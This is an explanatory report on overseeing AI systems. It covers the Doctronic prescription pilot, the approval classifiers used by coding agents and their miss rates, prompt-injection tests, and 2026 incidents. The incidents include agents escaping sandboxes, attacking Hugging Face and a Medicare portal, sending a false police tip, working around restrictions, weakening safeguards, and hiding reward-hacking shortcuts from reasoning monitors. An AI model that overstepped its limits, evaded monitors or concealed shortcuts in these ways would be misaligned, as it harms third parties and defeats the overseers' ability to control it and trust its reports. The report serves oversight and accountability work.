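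*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At the alarm threshold the researchers chose, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as customers should before using it.

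Epic nevertheless changed the model. Ross (2022) reported in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company had adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and now recommended training the model on each hospital's own patients. It also reduced the model's reliance on doctors' orders for antibiotics.

The antibiotic orders help explain why a developer's score can be too high. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model that uses the order as an input is partly repeating the doctor's judgment. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), also from Michigan, measured this effect. The Epic model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time using predictions from the whole hospital stay, but only 62% of the time using predictions made before patients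 met the criteria for sepsis, and 53% using those made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Silent trials can have the same problem, because the software still receives data about the doctors' actions even though the doctors don't see its output.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Doctronic sells prescription renewals directly to patients, so it has access to the evidence without going through a hospital. For $4, a Utah resident can ask its AI system to renew one of about 190 drugs. The system checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label and a national pharmacy database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. It either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start new prescriptions, change doses or renew controlled substances.

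The service would ordinarily break rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, so the state agreed to suspend some of those rules for a year. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which both parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases. The table's last column applies the rule of three to a record with no errors, assuming that each patient has one renewal and that reviewers would recognize every error.

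| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Error rates that a clean record would exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal | Above 1.2% (1 in 83) |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards | Above 0.3% (1 in 333) |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month | Depends on volume |

Finding no errors across the first two phases would rule out error rates above 0.24%, or about one in 417. In Phase Three, if the system handled 1,000 renewals a month, physicians would review 50 to 100 of them. Finding no errors in a month would then rule out only rates above 6% with 50 reviews, or above 3% with 100.

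These limits apply to the average renewal. The list of drugs includes vitamin D and antihistamines, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, for which a mistake can be far more dangerous. Cases involving vitamins are weak evidence about blood thinners, and 1,250 cases spread evenly over 190 drugs come to only six or seven per drug, too few to rule out an error rate of one in three for any of them.

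The agreement also lacks a numerical pass mark. In Phase One, Doctronic must measure how often its system approves a request, how often physicians agree and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. Phase Two adds the share of patients and pharmacists who ask for a human, and Phase Three adds customer satisfaction and speed. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before entering Phase Two, but does not specify what rate of physician agreement would be too low.

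Published accounts disagree even about how many cases are reviewed. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines, which would make Phase One several times longer. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in Phase Two, which would cut the reviews from 1,000 to about 100. If those reviews found no errors, they could rule out error rates above 3%, rather than above 0.3%. These reports may reflect changes to the plan, which the state can amend in writing, or they may be mistaken.

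### Doctronic's earlier evidence

Doctronic supported its application with a study whose authors included both of the company's founders. Across 500 urgent-care video consultations, the AI system's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and its treatment plan matched in 99.2%. State officials said the study informed their decision to proceed, according to Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026).

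The study tested the system in urgent care, where it has to work out what is wrong with a patient who has a new complaint. Renewing a prescription is a different task because the system has to notice when a drug the patient has taken for years is no longer suitable. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson described the 99% figure as agreement on prescriptions, which makes the study sound closer to the new service than it was. The measure also seems lenient, since the treatment plans matched in most cases where the diagnoses differed.

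Doctronic could have first run a silent trial, in which its system assessed real renewal requests while physicians decided them without seeing its answers. Phase One is safer for patients than unsupervised use, but the physicians judge a recommendation the system has already made, and they may be inclined to accept it.

### Results

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months, based on reviews by Doctronic's own physicians. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them and requested more information about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those remaining cases. At least one of the two physicians found renewal appropriate in 97% of the cases where the system had recommended it.

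The 97% agreement rate, which the company has cited publicly, depends on which cases received a second opinion. The first physicians agreed with the software in 91% of cases. Second physicians reviewed only the other 9%, so their opinions could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. They sided with the software in about six of every nine disputes, which raised the rate to 97%. If they had reviewed every case, and the two groups of physicians were interchangeable, they would also have objected to about six of every 91 renewals that the first physicians had accepted. Both physicians would then have approved about 85% of renewals.

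The remaining 3% matter most for the next phase, because at that rate about 30 of the 1,000 renewals in Phase Two would reach a pharmacy despite objections that two physicians would have raised. Most of these objections may be minor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, rates the disagreements reported by then as no more than "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also says that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

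For 28% of requests, the software also refused to renew the prescription or referred the request to a physician. Physicians considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Fewer needless referrals would help patients, but the system may also approve more requests that it shouldn't. Yet the agreement does not restart the count of patients when Doctronic changes its software.

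The Utah Investigative Journalism Project later obtained the data that Doctronic had reported to the state, and the radio station KUER published it in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January through September, and the AI completed fewer than 600. Two physicians reviewed renewals, and in 13 of them they disagreed with the AI and raised safety concerns.

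If the physicians reviewed only the renewals that the AI completed, 13 is more than 2% of them, so the rule of three, which assumes a clean record, does not apply. The low completion rate is also hard to reconcile with the system recommending renewal in 72% of cases. Patients may have abandoned many requests or asked for drugs that were not on the list. The five-month results did not include the number of cases behind the 72%.

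### What the reviewers could not see

The reviewing physicians judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, both the software and the physician could approve the wrong drug, and the case would count as agreement. State officials later told Utah's medical licensing board, in slides titled *Healthcare AI*, that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The comparison is sensible, but it can't reveal errors that occur because the AI and the physician were both missing the same information.

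Blood tests are the clearest example. The agreement requires the system to ask whether patients have completed the appropriate tests, but researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found nothing in the public documents showing that it can access the results. Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug on the list, needs this monitoring. In the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state considered whether to make access to patients' existing health records a condition of the pilot. Its slides for the board list improved requirements for such records.

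Someone would have to track patients' outcomes to find errors that the reviewers missed. Doctronic must report harm "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company. The agreement provides for an annual review of clinical outcomes, but only in Phase Three, after Doctronic has stopped reviewing every case.

### What the state receives and what it publishes

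Each month, Doctronic must report to the state how many renewals its system accepted and refused, how many of each a physician reviewed, and how often the physician agreed. The report must also include complaints and a random sample of cases, with patients' details removed. Doctronic must separately report its benchmark results and any harm it learns of, and file a final report within 30 days of the agreement's end.

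These requirements are better in one respect than those self-driving companies face, because Doctronic must report agreement on refusals as well as approvals, which lets the state see whether the system is becoming less cautious. An outside physician could use the random sample to check the company's judgments, as long as Doctronic does not choose the cases.

The public gets less information. The state has published the signed agreement and summaries of the results, but it classifies Doctronic's application as a protected record. After about three months, the state had received two monthly reports and agreed with Doctronic to change what data the company would collect, starting with the main safety measures. The state also mentioned an outside security test that found potential vulnerabilities to users who try to manipulate the system.

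In March 2026, *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* criticized the lack of plans for independent evaluation and for sharing the findings. The state had promised to make findings public in its launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce). It later started an independent review. According to Nonalgorithmic, ten volunteer clinicians, rather than an official auditor, are conducting it.

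### The dispute with the medical board

Doctronic promised in its proposal to share benchmark results with the state medical board. But the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in an April letter that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) reports that the state attributed the board's concerns to "misperceptions" and said the law did not require it to consult the board.

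The state refused to suspend the pilot, reasoning that the service was "already operating safely at the standard of care" because a physician was still reviewing every decision. That is a good reason to let Phase One continue, but it isn't evidence that the software would be safe in Phase Two, because that safety comes from the physicians. The state invited the board to examine the agreement rates and later set up a joint working group with it.

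The American College of Physicians made a narrower objection in June. It acknowledged that physicians were reviewing renewals at that stage, but opposed letting the AI approve them without a physician's review at the time of renewal. It argued that a refill request may be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Doctronic answers that delays in getting prescriptions also harm patients, because many stop taking drugs they need. A fair test would therefore compare patients who use the service with similar patients who renew in the usual way, and count the harm from both wrong renewals and missed doses. The state said in the spring that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

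It is also unclear whether Doctronic has federal approval. The agreement does not waive federal law, and Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the Food and Drug Administration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported that in July Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. About seven months into the pilot, Fierce Healthcare still placed the pilot in Phase One, and Nonalgorithmic's November account describes the later phases without saying that the company has reached them. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported in October that Utah was widening the programme with projects in areas such as acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, with evaluators from outside the companies.

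## Coding agents that act without asking for approval

A programmer who uses a coding agent approves its actions much as physicians approve Doctronic's renewals, but may do so hundreds of times a day. The agent is a language model with access to files and a command line. The programmer describes a task, then approves or refuses each step the agent proposes, such as editing a file, running a test or deleting a folder. To save time, the programmer can also approve some kinds of command in advance, such as every command that begins with "python".

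Permission to run Python scripts also lets an agent delete a company's files or send them to a stranger. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the American AI company Anthropic, reports that by June 2026 nearly half of the active command-line users of Claude Code, its coding agent, had written standing rules for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

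### Why approval weakens

Claude Code's users accept 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, which suggests that they read plans but approve commands with little attention. The 97% figure alone does not prove carelessness, because an attentive user would also accept 97% of requests if only 3% were bad.

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study measuring how often people approve dangerous commands. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing harmful. 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% when the dangerous request came early in the session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

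This directly estimates the supervisors' catch rate, which is missing from the driving cases. The estimate may be too low for programmers at work, because the testers were not risking their own code.

### How auto mode works

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, handles most approvals. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier doesn't check file reads or edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later. It checks nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to step in.

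The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could sway it. Its first stage quickly decides yes or no and leans towards blocking. A second stage reasons at more length about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic published the error rates for both stages.

| Test set | Actions | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
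|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions from employees' sessions | 10,000 | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 52 | Wrongly allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Wrongly allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40, but more than doubles the share of overreaching actions that get through. Anthropic accepted more risk in exchange for fewer interruptions, and published enough for outsiders to see the tradeoff.

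The classifier's 17% miss rate is the most important figure and the least certain. It represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could be from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic took the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which the classifier might miss more often.

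In most of the misses that staff examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

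Even with exact error rates, readers could not estimate the expected harm without knowing how often the agent attempts something dangerous, which Anthropic has not published. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a classifier with these error rates would let about two through, compared with 17 if 100 were dangerous.

### From an option to the default

At launch, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. On 14 August, it began making auto mode the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode, while scripted use and a health-privacy configuration still started with manual approval. Anthropic's *Choose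 a permission mode* says that users can switch modes at any time.

Anthropic justified the new default by comparing auto mode with an average user who clicks through approval prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the paid testers, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six of the 116 it missed, so adding one of them as a second check would have caught about one in 20 of its misses.

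The result is good evidence that the classifier beats an inattentive reviewer. It is weaker evidence for giving auto mode to everyone, because the default also applies to programmers who read each command, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The company also did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same study, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

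Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in the work they were doing. An AI model graded the sessions, and Anthropic does not say how many there were.

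In outside tests, the classifier's miss rate depended heavily on who wrote the test. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. The 7% figure includes attacks Apollo had shared with Anthropic, but the classifier also caught about half of its earlier misses on a set Anthropic never saw. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a separate stress test in which auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority.

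### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex in April 2026. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to reach outside it. With Auto-review, a separate AI agent gives that approval. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of automated review with 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and ran without review. The automated reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue four times and stopped to ask the user three times, so users were interrupted three times instead of 720.

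The reviewer agreed with 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. It may have been right to refuse some of the other 0.9%, because people who approve nearly everything will also approve some bad requests. The refusal rate drops to 0.07% when counted over all actions, including those in the sandbox that the reviewer never saw. Anthropic does not state whether its 10,000 ordinary actions include those that skip the classifier, so it is unclear whether its 0.4% should be compared with the 0.9% or the 0.07%.

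OpenAI's reviewer wrongly allowed 9.7% of synthetic cases in which an agent overreached. This figure is hard to compare with Anthropic's 17%, because Anthropic used real incidents and OpenAI did not publish its sample size. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they warn that it does not protect against a model that hides its intentions. OpenAI has released the code for Auto-review, however, so outsiders can build their own tests.

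Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products on the same attacks. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read, a technique known as prompt injection, and ran 72 scenarios ten times against each model. None of the attacks worked on three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

Those results favour Claude but are weak evidence for auto mode, because only 0.09% of attacks worked on Anthropic's models even without it. OpenAI's Auto-review made a much larger measured difference, reducing the attack success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. OpenAI had released a newer version by the time Anthropic published the comparison.

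### How people supervise agents in practice

Before auto mode existed, Anthropic studied how much freedom users gave its agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from other companies' products that run on Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could see only single actions in the other products, and they sampled 998,481 of these actions.

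| Claude Code users | Newer | Experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran with no manual approval | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two trends as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* instead emphasizes how little interruptions increase. Both readings fit the data, since the interruption rate nearly doubles but experienced users still don't interrupt about 91% of turns.

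The interruption rate is also a poor measure of safety supervision. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% of interruptions came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users stopped the agent because they had enough help to continue alone. The study does not report how many interruptions prevented harm.

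In the other companies' products, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. People therefore seem to supervise less where mistakes are harder to spot. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

The study also covers only one company's models, and privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the underlying conversations to check Claude's labels. They could not tell whether a customer's staff reviewed the work later, or whether a risky action was real or part of a test. The experienced group contains only people who kept using Claude Code for hundreds of sessions. It leaves out users who lost confidence in the tool and quit, which could make trust appear to grow more with experience than it does.

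### What fewer interventions can mean

Among Anthropic employees, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Suppose the agent made six mistakes per session at first and the user corrected 90% of them, which gives 5.4 interventions. The average would fall to 3.3 if the agent improved and made fewer than four mistakes while the user stayed just as alert, or if the agent still made six mistakes but the user caught only 55% of them. The user might also notice every mistake but trust the agent to fix some of them without help.

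The agent's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which is some evidence for the first explanation. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and a task can succeed even if the agent did something dangerous along the way. The later study with paid testers supports the explanation that attention fades, at least when people approve one command after another. To separate the causes, a company could plant known errors in its employees' sessions, as Anthropic did with the testers, and check finished work for mistakes that nobody corrected at the time.

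Auto mode makes the trend harder to follow because users now see far fewer approval requests. A drop in refusals or interruptions after August 2026 may reflect only the new default.

### What developers publish about their agents

Anthropic and OpenAI publish more than most companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 facts about each of 30 widely used agents, including business tools and agents that operate a web browser, based on a search for public information as of 31 December 2025. Eight of the 45 facts concern safety and evaluation.

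| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A system card (a safety and testing report) for the agent itself | 4 |
| No results from the developer's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information on testing by outsiders | 23 |
| Results on capability benchmarks | 9 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Claude Code was the only agent with public information in all eight safety categories. Across the 30 agents, 135 of the 240 safety entries were empty. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four of the 13 most autonomous agents disclosed any safety evaluation of the agent itself.

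The many developers who build agents on another company's model should not rely on that company's safety report alone, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also determine what it can damage. In the Trajectory Labs test, the same OpenAI model was more than three times as vulnerable with full access as with Auto-review, a difference that a report on the model alone would not show.

An empty entry means that the researchers found no public information, though the developer may still have done testing. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to send corrections, but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. They also checked for the most basic form of intervention, a way to stop the agent while it is running. They found a documented pause or stop control for 20 agents, but none for four that can act autonomously, including IBM's watsonx and HubSpot's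 Breeze.

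## AI agents inside the companies that build them

Anthropic and OpenAI also use coding agents for their own research, often running on models they have not released. Outsiders can see less of this work than in any of the earlier cases. Riders film robotaxis, police can stop them, and pharmacists see the prescriptions that Doctronic renews. An agent running experiments on its developer's computers has no customers, and usually only employees see what it does. Outsiders learn of a mistake only if the company announces it or the agent affects somebody else's systems.

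OpenAI's internal use of AI agents has grown quickly. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues) reports that nearly everyone at the company uses Codex, and that its median researcher generated more than 50 times as much AI output in June 2026 as in November 2025. OpenAI's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), estimates that by mid-August agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Even if the researchers had done nothing but watch the agents, they could have spent only about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work.

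### OpenAI's 46% estimate

On 18 November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimating that in October agents working without human intervention completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). These task times are also estimates.

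For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at their tasks, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It used an updated method in November. If that method also leaves out uncertain tasks, the reported share of tasks completed unaided could differ widely from the share across all tasks. For example, if the classifier could determine the outcome of 600 of 1,000 tasks and found that agents completed 276 of those unaided, the reported share would be 46%. The share of all 1,000 tasks could be anywhere from 28%, if agents completed none of the other 400 unaided, to 68%, if they completed all of them. To check the estimate, an outsider would need the number of tasks, the share left out, and how often the classifier agrees with the researchers who set the tasks.

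The researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that those choices may have changed, so the rise does not by itself show that the agents improved. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models. If a team's agents did only these two jobs, and monitoring grew from a tenth to two-fifths of their tasks, their combined success rate would rise from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents. Monitoring was one of the uses that grew notably between January and August. But researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which could have lowered the success rate.

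In the 46% figure, "without human intervention" describes only what happened while the agent was working, and a researcher may have reviewed every line afterwards or none. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. Some of those interventions may have stopped a harmful action, while others may only have supplied missing information, as many interventions by Claude Code users do.

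OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes the company as saying that humans are "still central to AI development". The usage data partly support this, because high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. But people can choose every project without checking how the agents carry it out. Monitoring a training run is also a form of supervision, so agents at OpenAI now do some of the supervising. The 79% success rate does not show how many of the other 21% were problems an agent missed.

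### The incidents of 2026

The best-known incident became public because the victim noticed it. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The agents broke out of their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 700 agents took part. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, and OpenAI admitted its role within days.

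Those affected by other incidents waited longer to find out. In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". For about three months, the portal's operators did not know to check their records for damage by the agent.

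In July, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic made the incident public in October (Fortune, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The police had received the tip in July, but people outside a company can do little to identify such an incident if nothing shows that the message came from an AI company's agent.

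Anthropic disclosed the Philadelphia case in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), along with other unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

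The number of incidents at OpenAI is in dispute. OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A month later, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents "over 80 times" during testing. The suit alleges that OpenAI had disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). If so, about two-thirds were unpublished. Those may have been less serious than the published ones, but outsiders cannot judge that without descriptions.

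The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's office had subpoenaed OpenAI in late September. According to Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, the office complains that OpenAI responded with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has ruled on these claims, which resemble the dispute over what Cruise gave its regulators. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

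### Incidents without a rate

Outsiders could not calculate a rate even from a complete list from OpenAI, because they do not know how many sessions its agents ran or how many actions the agents took. OpenAI does publish what its agent use would cost at list prices. For the median researcher, this was $2,400 a day in October, 62% more than in September. But cost is a poor measure of how much the agents do, because it also rises when researchers switch to more expensive models.

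Anthropic has published more about the size of its searches. On 30 July it disclosed that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic had reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity test runs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company later searched 481 million transcripts (records of what its models had written and done) and reported four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner.

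Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. If all four were among the 141,000 test runs, the rate for that kind of work was about one in 35,000. The second figure is more useful for judging whether such tests are safe, because in most of the other transcripts the model probably had no instruction to attack anything. A company that reports only the rate across all transcripts could make a risky activity look very safe.

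Anthropic also released the transcript of one incident. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, which partly explains why they attacked real systems. But when Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater chance of real harm. Other researchers can examine the transcript and disagree with Anthropic's view that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, although they cannot tell from one transcript how typical it is.

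Anthropic's later findings also depended on what it searched for. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a follow-up review in which Anthropic looked for models that had broken out of a sandbox or used a gap in one. In the evaluations it had run inside its own sandbox tools, it found no escapes to outside systems. It found that models had used configuration mistakes, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This kind of search would probably miss a false tip to the police from an agent that was allowed to use the internet.

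KQED reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers to have disclosed that their models escaped containment. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI may have had no such incidents, or may have had some and not disclosed them. Ranking companies by their published incidents would therefore penalise OpenAI and Anthropic for disclosing theirs.

### What happened when Google penalised reported shortcuts

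Google described a related problem in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026). One training run penalised a model for taking shortcuts, which are ways of earning a good score without doing the task as intended. By accident, the penalty also applied to the reasoning the model wrote before answering. The number of shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who counted only the openly discussed shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

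If the public or a regulator penalises a company for each incident it reports, the company can lower its published count either by having fewer incidents or by reporting fewer of them. Apple's count of disengagements, for example, fell when the company narrowed its definition of the term.

The comparison is limited because training adjusts a model directly towards whatever earns a higher score, whereas a company's managers know that hiding an incident may be illegal and that an employee, a victim or a court may expose it. Google's result also comes from one accidental change in one training run. The result is a reason to check a falling incident count against records the company did not select, but it is not evidence that AI companies respond to penalties as the model did.

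### What the law requires

Three laws set reporting duties for the developers of the most capable models. All three cover internal use to some extent, but most of the required information goes to governments.

| Law | Internal use | Serious incidents | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework that covers internal use; summaries of internal-use risk assessments for the state, normally every three months | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days | The framework; anonymised yearly summaries of incidents from 2027 |
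| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | A safety framework similar to California's | To an office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | The framework; yearly reports from the office |
| EU AI Act, enforceable against these developers since August 2026 | Risk assessments and documentation, mainly for the EU's AI Office | To the AI Office "without undue delay" | No general publication of incident reports |

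SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. KQED explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. It also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk, unless the developer designed a test to bring out that behaviour. The law counts harm as catastrophic if it involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in at another company, a breached government portal and a false police tip can all fall well below these thresholds.

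California could learn more from the quarterly summaries that companies submit, because these concern internal use even when nothing has gone wrong. But the law exempts the summaries from public records requests and lets each company propose a schedule other than quarterly. They also cover only catastrophic risk, so a company could submit one without disclosing how many actions its agents took or how many a person reviewed.

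The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes serious harm to property and breaches of fundamental rights. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the law asks for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. But the law does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts tests like OpenAI's, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The exemption may not cover the whole attack, because OpenAI said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market.

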